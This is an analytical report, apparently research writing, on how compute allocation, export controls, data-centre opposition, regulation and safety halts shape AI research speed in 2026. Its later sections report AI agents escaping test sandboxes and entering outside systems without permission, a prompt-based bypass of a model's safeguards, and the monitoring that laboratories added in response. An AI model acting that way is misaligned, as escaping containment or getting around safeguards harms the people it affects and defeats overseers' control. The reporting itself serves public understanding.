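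But whether products helped depends on what the laboratory would have had without them. If it had closed them at the start and given research all 100 units, it would have had more research compute than it did with products for about the first eight months, even if it never bought another chip. By the end of the year, it would have needed 32% more chips to match the 132 units. If the growth rate and the 40% share stayed the same for a second year, the laboratory with products would have 436 units for research. To match that, the laboratory without products would have had to more than quadruple its compute in two years, with no income from customers.

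In this example, products slow research at first and speed it up later. A laboratory might therefore do better to drop its products when takeoff begins if it expects takeoff to last only a few months. Scott Alexander expects companies to drop most new releases at that point. If the laboratory expects takeoff to be years away, it would do better to keep its products.

### The economic feedback loop

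Better AI earns more money, which pays for more research, which improves AI further. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this loop in a model of the whole economy, along with a technological loop in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Ideas also get harder to find, which weakens both loops, but growth keeps accelerating if the loops together are strong enough to overcome this.

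A simple simulation based on trends in AI progress assumes full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors. Within six years, the model reaches a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. The simulation shows that the two loops could combine to produce explosive growth, but it doesn't forecast how quickly any particular laboratory could get chips.

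Cunningham and colleagues note that the economic loop also works inside a single company, where revenue plays the part of economic output, and they consider it self-evident that this is already happening. They write the condition for acceleration as a sum:

software loop + training loop + research-compute loop > 1.

Each term measures how strongly progress feeds back into further progress, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. In the software loop, better algorithms improve AI, which then finds better algorithms. In the training loop, better AI earns more revenue, which buys more training compute and data. In the research-compute loop, the revenue pays for experiments and for running AI researchers.

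Suppose the three strengths are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 (invented numbers). The software loop would die out on its own, but the sum is 1.1, so progress would accelerate. Products could therefore determine whether the acceleration lasts. The explosion would no longer be software-only, because the laboratory would keep adding hardware.

The formula assumes that compute accumulates in proportion to revenue, and that a growing company can buy more chips without much effect on their price. The second assumption is reasonable for a small company but less so for the leading laboratories, which already have much of the world's AI compute. When one of these laboratories earns more and buys more chips, it partly takes chips from the others or drives up the price. The loop is therefore probably stronger for a single laboratory than for the field as a whole.

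The loop is also slow. Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their main calculation, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to take longer than the software loop. Capacity is ordered 12 to 18 months ahead, so if a takeoff lasted only a few months, the income earned during it would buy few chips that arrived in time. Income from earlier years would matter much more.

### When the product is a research tool

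How much a product conflicts with research depends on what the product does. A video app uses chips without helping anyone design a better model. A coding agent can write software for experiments as well as for customers, so a laboratory that improves it for sale also improves its own research tools.

Coding agents are now among the industry's most successful products. Demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has driven much of the company's growth. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes much of that growth more broadly to businesses using Claude for software and office work. OpenAI moved compute from Sora to coding in response to commercial demand, but the change may also have sped up its research.

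The interests of commercial products and research overlap only partly. Claude Code gave researchers better tools, but it also increased competition for the chips they use. Its unexpected success caused a compute shortage at Anthropic in the spring of 2026, serious enough that one of the company's founders visited Elon Musk to negotiate for more compute.

The success of coding models has also narrowed what laboratories work on. Google has shifted its focus to them after seeing competitors profit. Dai said that the top laboratories feel they have to build the best coding model because none wants to be second to reach human-level AI, and that this pressure makes it harder to justify experimental projects with no obvious revenue. Concentrating on coding should speed up AI research if coding ability is what automates it, but if progress also needs abilities such as visual reasoning, laboratories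 may be neglecting something they will need later.

### Laboratories without products

If products mainly slowed research, laboratories with few or no products should have an advantage. Some founders of such laboratories do say they have better access to compute than they had at Google. Anna Goldie left Google DeepMind and co-founded Ricursive Intelligence, although Google had offered her more compute to stay. She said the start-up had since obtained about as much compute as Google had offered, and that she no longer had to ask "like 10 layers above me" for permission to use it. Dai values certainty more, because nobody can take away compute that Elorian has paid for.

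These founders have gained control over their compute, but they still have far less of it than a leading laboratory. If Ricursive spent all of the $335 million it has raised on chips, that would be less than 6% of what Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in six months. The amount Google offered Goldie was for one group of researchers, and a start-up that matched it would still not have enough to train a frontier model.

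Well-known founders also find it easier to raise money and get chips. One start-up backed by the investment firm Y Combinator needed just 120 chips for two months in 2025 and couldn't find a suitable contract. A company without products may be the best place to work on a promising idea that needs only modest compute. These examples don't show that such a company could keep up at the frontier, where each test needs far more compute.

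### FutureSearch's prediction

Schwarz and colleagues doubted that many leading laboratories would put most of their resources into AI for their own use. Anthropic's figures seem to contradict this, since at least 66% of its compute spending in early 2026 went to training, research and internal use, but that category includes training the models it sells. The same training run can produce both a product and an automated researcher, so no accounts could fully separate commercial spending from spending on internal AI.

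They were right that commercial aims would shape what laboratories worked on, as Google's researchers found. They seem to have underestimated how closely those aims would match the goal of automating research. Their main example was OpenAI's focus on consumer revenue, but a year later OpenAI closed a consumer app to make room for coding and business products. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and says the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. This is a commentator's summary of a document written to sell shares, but a company that put products ahead of automated research would be unlikely to describe its plans that way.

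FutureSearch also thought it possible but uncertain that the leading laboratory would reach $100 billion in revenue by mid-2027, revenue that AI 2027 had assumed would pay for an automated workforce. At the end of October 2026, Anthropic's sales were running at an annual rate of $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month. At that pace, the rate would pass $100 billion around the new year.

An annual rate is a projection from recent sales, and Anthropic's actual revenue over the 12 months to September was about $35 billion. Growth has also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue. Still, monthly growth of less than 3% would now be enough to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2027.

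## How do governments affect the supply of chips, sites and people?

Governments can prevent AI laboratories from buying chips they have the money for. Chinese developers have faced this since 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of its most advanced AI chips. Governments also decide where companies may build data centres and connect them to the grid, what duty they pay on imported equipment, and whether a foreign researcher may take a job. These rules affect trade, construction or hiring first, and their later effect on research is much harder to measure.

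China is the closest thing to a test of that effect. Chinese laboratories build the same kinds of models as American laboratories but have restricted access to the best chips. If research depends on experiments as heavily as the more pessimistic estimates suggest, Chinese models should be falling further behind American ones.

### American rules on chips for China

The US government wants its export controls to slow Chinese AI research. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the December 2024 rules, which added controls on high-bandwidth memory, were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI.

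A year later, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chip. Under a January 2026 rule, officials review each application to export the H200, AMD's MI325X or similar chips, instead of presuming they will refuse it. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists three conditions: shipments to China can't exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use, the chips must pass independent tests in the US, and they incur a 25% tariff as they pass through the country. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

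Sales to China were small, though the country had once provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue (RTTNews, *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders*, 2026). By May the US had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any. The companies had held back after guidance from their own government (Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). Beijing wanted them to use Chinese chips and reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in American ones.

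In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, but around 600,000 more were still in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that the company gave no reason. The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100, so the chips in Hong Kong were equivalent to about a third of OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025. Beijing's policy, as well as Washington's, kept that compute from Chinese laboratories.

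Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, had advised that they didn't cover renting out computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS closed much of that gap on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. Linked data centres count together towards that limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

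The US rule on remote access to AI chips abroad sets a limit equal to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), far fewer than the hundreds of thousands or more that a leading American laboratory uses. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and using rented chips to train models for Chinese companies also requires one.

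The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. That is about five or six times what licensed sales to China would bring in over a year at the autumn rate. If the forecast is roughly right, Chinese companies were getting far more compute through other countries than through licensed exports, although some of the lost sales would be to buyers in the five countries who have no Chinese customers.

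Nvidia expects no fall in total revenue, because other customers are waiting. While chips are scarce, an export control mostly changes who gets them. It could slow research in China and speed it up slightly at American laboratories, with little effect on the world's total compute.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into a single score. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14 months.

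More recent estimates disagree about whether the gap is widening. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered the most capable Chinese model so far, and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI's private tests put it closer to GPT-5 than to the much newer American models that DeepSeek had claimed it roughly matched. CAISI thinks the gap is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests the agency may have a political agenda, and notes that an independent index shows a fairly constant gap.

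Britain's AI Security Institute judged the same DeepSeek model and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable to American models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Both models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models from any country have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

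Part of the disagreement comes from how people calculate the lag. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that laboratories release models at intervals, so there is rarely an American model with the same score as a Chinese one. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 120 in July, and a Chinese model scores 110 in October. The Chinese model is three months behind if it is compared with the July model and nine months behind if it is compared with the January one. A line drawn between the two American scores reaches 110 in April, which makes the lag six months.

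The AI gap between the US and China looks smaller when it is measured in test scores instead of time. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). A gap of a few per cent can still represent several months of work, especially on a test where all the best models score close to the maximum.

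Whichever estimate is best, the lag has grown more slowly than we would expect if compute were a severe bottleneck. Suppose Chinese laboratories had a tenth of the compute of American ones and so, on Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess, made algorithmic progress at 40% of the American pace. If algorithms account for half of all progress, and training compute grew at the same rate in both countries, Chinese AI would advance at 70% of the American pace overall. It would fall another 3.6 months behind each year, or about 11 months over three years. None of the recent estimates shows the lag growing that much.

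### Why the lag doesn't isolate compute

Chinese laboratories may have had much more compute than one would expect from the export rules. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, from January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that a lot of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Smuggling adds an unknown amount to the supply. BIS said it chose the five countries for its new licences because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

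This renting suggests that Chinese companies were short of chips at home, but it also means the lag doesn't show how they would do without foreign compute. The November rule may provide a better test. If the US enforces it and rented chips were important, Chinese models should start to fall further behind in 2027, though countermeasures from Beijing could make the result harder to interpret.

Chinese laboratories can also learn from American ones. Once they see a method work in an American model, they can skip many of the experiments that led to it. They can also train their own models on the released model's answers. Both would keep the lag from growing even if Chinese researchers would progress much more slowly on their own. In the three-year calculation above, copying would need to make up only 3.6 months of progress a year to keep the lag constant.

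Talent could lengthen or shorten the lag. scaling01 lists it among the many things that affect how fast a laboratory progresses, along with the speed-up from the laboratory's own AI systems. A less experienced laboratory would trail even with equal compute, while an exceptional one could mask the effects of a compute shortage. Comparing released models may also understate how far ahead American laboratories are internally, since Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview before the public could.

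Scarcity may also have changed what Chinese researchers work on. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, American laboratories use plentiful chips to push performance as far as possible, while Chinese ones look for efficiency and may give up some performance. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that laboratories would look for different algorithms if they expected compute to stay scarce, and Chinese developers have had more reason to do this than their American rivals. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model in five of seven tests, though this doesn't show that it took less compute to develop.

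The Chinese case is good evidence that a laboratory can stay within a year of the frontier without having the most compute. It is much weaker evidence about a takeoff, in which the leading laboratory would have to make new discoveries with a fixed stock of chips and no one ahead of it to learn from.

### Opposition to data centres in the United States

American laboratories can buy chips, but they also need sites for data centres. The Economist reported that developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first quarter of 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), which counts more broadly, reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the same quarter. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) puts the total for all of 2025 at $156 billion.

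Estimates of data center investment cancelled in the third quarter differ by a factor of two. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) cites the data service Heatmap Pro's estimate of about $130 billion cancelled after local opposition. Another company, Relae, counted 16 cancelled projects worth $64 billion, compared with seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five (McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*). Heatmap thinks its own figure is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned spending.

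These sums can't be converted directly into lost compute, because developers announce far more than they build and a company that loses a site in one county can try another. Construction starts are a better guide. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) used satellite images to find when foundations and steel went in.

| Period | Capacity on which construction began |
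|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | about 5 GW |
| April to June 2026 | 11.7 GW |
| July to September 2026 | 8.4 GW |
| October 2026 alone | 4.6 GW |

In the third quarter of 2026, construction starts fell by 28% from a record high, but they were still 55% higher than a year before. October was the second-biggest month ever for starts. Three buildings made up more than a third of that month's total, including one for Anthropic and one for Oracle and OpenAI. The US had 58 gigawatts of capacity under construction, almost as much as the 65 gigawatts already operating.

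Some delays have little to do with opposition. Analysts at Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of the AI data centres planned for 2026 in the US to be late or cancelled, mainly because developers couldn't get electrical equipment or enough power (Sims, 2026, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*). The property firm CBRE found that capacity under construction fell from 6.35 to 5.99 gigawatts in 2025. Business Report's *Is America’s data center boom slowing down?* links the fall to permits and zoning as well as power. CBRE evidently counts a much narrower set of buildings than Cleanview, so the two trends don't necessarily conflict.

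State governments could have a larger effect than county refusals. New York stopped issuing permits for large new data centres in July, for up to a year. This probably had little effect on the leading laboratories, because the state hadn't attracted the largest sites, according to Associated Press' *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026). But after the November elections, nine states had a governor or governor-elect who had promised a pause or already imposed one, and those states held 41% of planned American capacity. Most of the promises concern projects that haven't started. Cleanview estimates that a data centre opening today reflects a decision made two years ago, so a pause in 2027 would mostly reduce the compute available in 2028 and 2029.

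### The Texas pause

In Texas, one of the nine states, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit on 3 August 2026 of every data centre trying to join the state's main grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, immediately paused its first group study of large power users and stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres.

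The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, but the grid pause was apparently still in force at the end of the month, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT's reports were due on 10 December. SpaceX soon received an air-pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre. The resumption may be brief, because Abbott lost re-election and his successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers agree on stricter rules, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

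The pause was reported to cover 1,800 projects requesting 474 gigawatts of power, about five times the most the Texas grid has ever supplied, but most of that demand was never likely to materialize. In September, ERCOT placed 204 projects, totaling 66 gigawatts, in its top tier and excluded 373 others from the study. Even 66 gigawatts is more than the whole country had under construction, so a long pause on those projects would matter.

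Companies could avoid parts of the pause. Projects that generate their own power, and those in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, may not have needed ERCOT's approval (National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). In October two campaign groups noticed that the environmental agency was still approving some construction permits, which it then suspended (Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). Construction of a 450-megawatt building for Microsoft in Abilene also began that month, presumably under existing approvals.

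### Federal help with construction

The federal government has mostly tried to speed up construction. In the summer of 2025, Trump issued an executive order that eased federal permits for data centres. O'Donovan's *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom* describes the order as part of making data centres a national priority. Construction starts more than doubled over the following year, but the order may have contributed little to this, because demand for compute was growing so fast.

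Easier federal permits also don't remove the obstacles that have stopped most projects. Local governments blocked 11 of the 16 projects that Relae counted, and the state imposed the Texas pauses. Developers have had some success in court. Hill County, Texas, withdrew a one-year ban on data centres in rural areas after a developer sued. It is unclear whether such lawsuits would work against a state.

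### From late buildings to slower research

A simple calculation shows how much a general delay could matter. Suppose capacity doubles every seven months, as the world's stock of AI chips did from 2022 to 2025, and all new capacity arrives three months late. A laboratory with 100 units of compute planned to have 200 in seven months. Instead it has the amount it had planned for month four, about 149 units, which is 26% less. The fraction that remains is

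2^(−3/7) = 0.74.

The shortfall stays at 26% as long as all new capacity arrives three months late. If capacity doubles only every nine months, which is closer to the recent rate, the shortfall is 21%. With the original, faster doubling, the shortfall is about 11% if the delay affects only 41% of new capacity, which is the share of American plans that are in the nine states.

Losing compute would slow research by a smaller percentage. If Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess extends to these cases, a laboratory with 26% less compute than planned would do research about 11% more slowly, and one with 11% less compute about 4% more slowly. These figures are for a laboratory that cuts experiments in proportion to its lost compute. It could instead limit customers' use to protect research, or cut research further to keep its income. The largest laboratories can also outbid others for available capacity.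 If they do, smaller companies would lose more of their compute.

So far, the only evidence of harm is one slower quarter of construction, which was followed by a strong month. Most buildings due to have opened by now got their permits before the opposition grew.

### Tariffs and visas

Schwarz and colleagues used tariffs as their example of how governments might change AI timelines. A tariff has the clearest effect on a laboratory with a fixed budget. If chips cost 25% more, the same money buys 20% fewer of them. But when manufacturers have sold everything they can make, a tariff in one country changes who pays and perhaps where the chips go, without reducing the number of chips in the world. The 25% tariff on H200s bound for China doesn't directly raise the price of compute in American data centres.

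Tariffs on other equipment might matter more, because a data centre can't open without transformers and batteries. The Trump administration hoped that steep tariffs would bring manufacturing back to the US, but Sims reports that domestic production still falls short and that AI companies still rely on Chinese components. So the tariffs raise costs without having ended the shortage. The number of construction starts nevertheless more than doubled in the year after the tariffs of April 2025. It might have grown faster without them, but that effect would be hard to separate from the surge in demand.

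Visa rules affect the supply of researchers. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B visa, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Paying the fee for 1,000 researchers would cost a laboratory $100 million, less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A start-up or a university would find the fee much harder to afford.

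Visa refusals and long waits could do more damage than fees, because a laboratory can't make up for them with money. Even then, a researcher who can't move to California may do the same work in the company's London office, or join a competitor elsewhere. The competitor can then benefit from the first laboratory's loss, as happened when researchers left Google. If research labour and compute are strong complements, and compute is the scarcer of the two, losing some researchers would slow progress only slightly. The loss would matter more if those researchers were the few who judge which experiments are worth running.

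## How do laws, investigations and safety halts affect training and release?

Governments can restrict what a laboratory trains and when it releases the result, even if it has the chips, site and staff it needs. The laws in force in 2026 require developers to test models, publish documents and report accidents, but mostly do not restrict training. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves caused the longest reported interruptions to training that year, when they stopped some of their research to improve its safeguards.

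### Laws on frontier developers

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which GPT-4 probably exceeded in 2023. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, so this duty can begin before training ends. The developer doesn't need permission to continue, but it must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Most of the Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market.

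The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $1 billion for Anthropic, based on its revenue for the 12 months to September. A withdrawal would stop European sales, but the developer could probably still use the model in its own research and train a successor.

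California's law, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, which is one of the few legal duties that concern research more than release. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than seven minutes of Anthropic's sales at their October rate.

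New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Illinois's own law on frontier developers adds another set of requirements to track.

The European, Californian and New York laws set no waiting period before training or release, but developers need time to run the tests and write the reports. There are no good public figures for how long this takes. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), in the weeks before Claude Fable 5 launched, the company's own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the model's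 safeguards. Many people worked at once, so the testing may not have caused a long delay, and Anthropic would probably have done much of it without any law.

Under a voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. No court can enforce the accord, so it delays training or release only if a company chooses to wait for its auditor.

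### Federal interventions and investigations

The Trump administration had generally taken a light-touch approach to AI, and an executive order favored voluntary measures over licensing, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026). But the government intervened against individual companies several times in 2026.

In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to provide a version of its model without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon and its partners could no longer use Anthropic's products. The ban threatened Anthropic's income but didn't restrict its research.

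The government reacted most strongly to the Mythos models in June, two months after Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. On 12 June the government restricted access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had built Fable 5 on Mythos 5 and released it with extra safeguards. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Both measures limited who could use a finished model.

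An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. An investigation takes up the time of lawyers, managers and perhaps some researchers, but it doesn't stop a training run. The effect could be greater if the FTC later seeks binding conditions on how the companies test or release models.

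### Who suspended Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for about 18 days in June 2026 to comply with a US government order.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It used export-control powers to bar every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Tom's Hardware, the company disabled both models worldwide because it couldn't verify its users' nationality.

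Other sources support Anthropic's account. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order. The firm knew of no earlier case in which the US had used export controls this way. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, also attributed the order to the Commerce Department.

Anthropic said the order lacked a detailed explanation of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, replied that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could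 find them without any bypass.

On 27 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls (post reproduced in Willison, 2026), and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block more than 99% of attempts to use the Amazon researchers' technique. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had reviewed the new safeguards.

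MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that some routine coding and debugging requests to the restored model would temporarily go to an older model, Opus 4.8, while Anthropic made the classifier more precise. Anthropic also promised to let the government evaluate future models before release, which could delay them if the government's tests take longer than the company's own.

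The order also affected research, because Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to its two best models. They could still use Opus 4.8, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that training stopped. If half of the researchers had lost access and each had got 10% less done with the older model (both numbers are invented), Anthropic would have lost slightly less than one day of research over the 18 days. The suspension doesn't seem to have reduced income much either, since revenue grew by 144% in the quarter that contained it.

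A similar order could do much more damage to a laboratory where AI systems did most of the research. Losing the best model would remove much of the research labour, and foreign staff might be unable to supervise the rest.

### What OpenAI stopped

Starting in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their own work, mostly after AI agents escaped their test environments or entered other organisations' systems without permission.

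| Work that stopped | Length of halt | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | two weeks | resumed by 18 August |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | until 28 August | resumed |
| OpenAI: training and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days | resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | several weeks | mostly resumed by 31 August |
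| Anthropic: outside tests of unreleased models' hacking ability | no end date given | still paused on 31 August |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next frontier model | at least six weeks | planned to start in January 2027 |

In July, OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then checked each type of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards, but doesn't quantify the delays.

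During the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, OpenAI strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs continued while the largest planned run remained on hold. In mid-August, many experiments with the Astra model were also on hold until more secure environments were available. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to those environments first, so research on making models more capable was probably delayed longest. *Path to Astra* later reported that OpenAI had restarted the large run on 28 August.

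The September pause was shorter but covered more. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, including tool use by its own staff. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company saying that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident behind the pause to 2 September, but other reports give 20 September, which fits an 11-day pause much better.

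During those days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and cut frontier training off from the internet before it resumed. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said they had found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, so the company may have to stop again.

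The two pauses with a known length lasted 25 days in total, or about 14% of the second half of 2026. OpenAI probably lost a much smaller share of its research, because work on other models continued and used most of the chips that the August restrictions on Astra had freed. But some experiments stayed paused long after the two weeks ended, so some projects may have lost more than 25 days.

### Monitoring after the halts

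Some safeguards continue to use compute after training resumes. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. At that rate, work that took 100 chips would take 120, so a fixed number of chips would do about a sixth less of it.

If monitored work accounted for half of a laboratory's research compute, the laboratory would lose about 8% of its useful research compute. Based on Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess about the value of compute, that loss would slow research by about 3.4%, or 12 days a year. The real slowdown may be quite different, since OpenAI says the overhead varies a lot between types of work. But a small permanent overhead could eventually set research back more than the pauses that attracted so much attention.

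Monitoring can also cause new interruptions. OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious security breach within 30 minutes of an alert. Anthropic has built a similar monitoring tool, according to Fortune (2026). Laboratories might lose time to many short, unreported stops if false alarms are common, but tools that work well could prevent some of the longer halts.

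### What Anthropic stopped

In early April, before it paused any training, Anthropic began assigning about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Gizmodo quotes the company as saying that this work would replace other work, "including research", where necessary. Product engineers don't usually design new training methods, so reassigning them probably slowed research less than reassigning 150 researchers would have.

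After disclosing three incidents in July, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, while work in lower-risk environments could continue. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

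On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay, with pretraining of the company's next frontier model to start in January instead of November (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei wanted more time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and to improve its alignment. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that no incident had prompted the decision and that he was prepared to wait beyond January.

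A six-week delay to pretraining could set research back by less than six weeks, because experiments can continue and the eventual training run can use what researchers discover in the meantime. If Anthropic divides its compute roughly as OpenAI did in 2024, the final run uses only a small part of it, and the company can use the chips meant for that run for other research until January.

The change in staffing may matter more. Anthropic moved over 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to projects such as alignment. These employees had worked directly on frontier models, so moving them took more away from capabilities research than moving product engineers had. The loss will be smaller if AI agents can take over much of their old work.

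### Keeping a new model out of research

Anthropic has also begun an experiment in which its staff may not use a new frontier model for research aimed at building stronger ones during the first 14 days after training. Safety research is exempt, according to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*. Amodei is concerned that this feedback loop could speed up AI development so much that researchers wouldn't have time to assess the risks.

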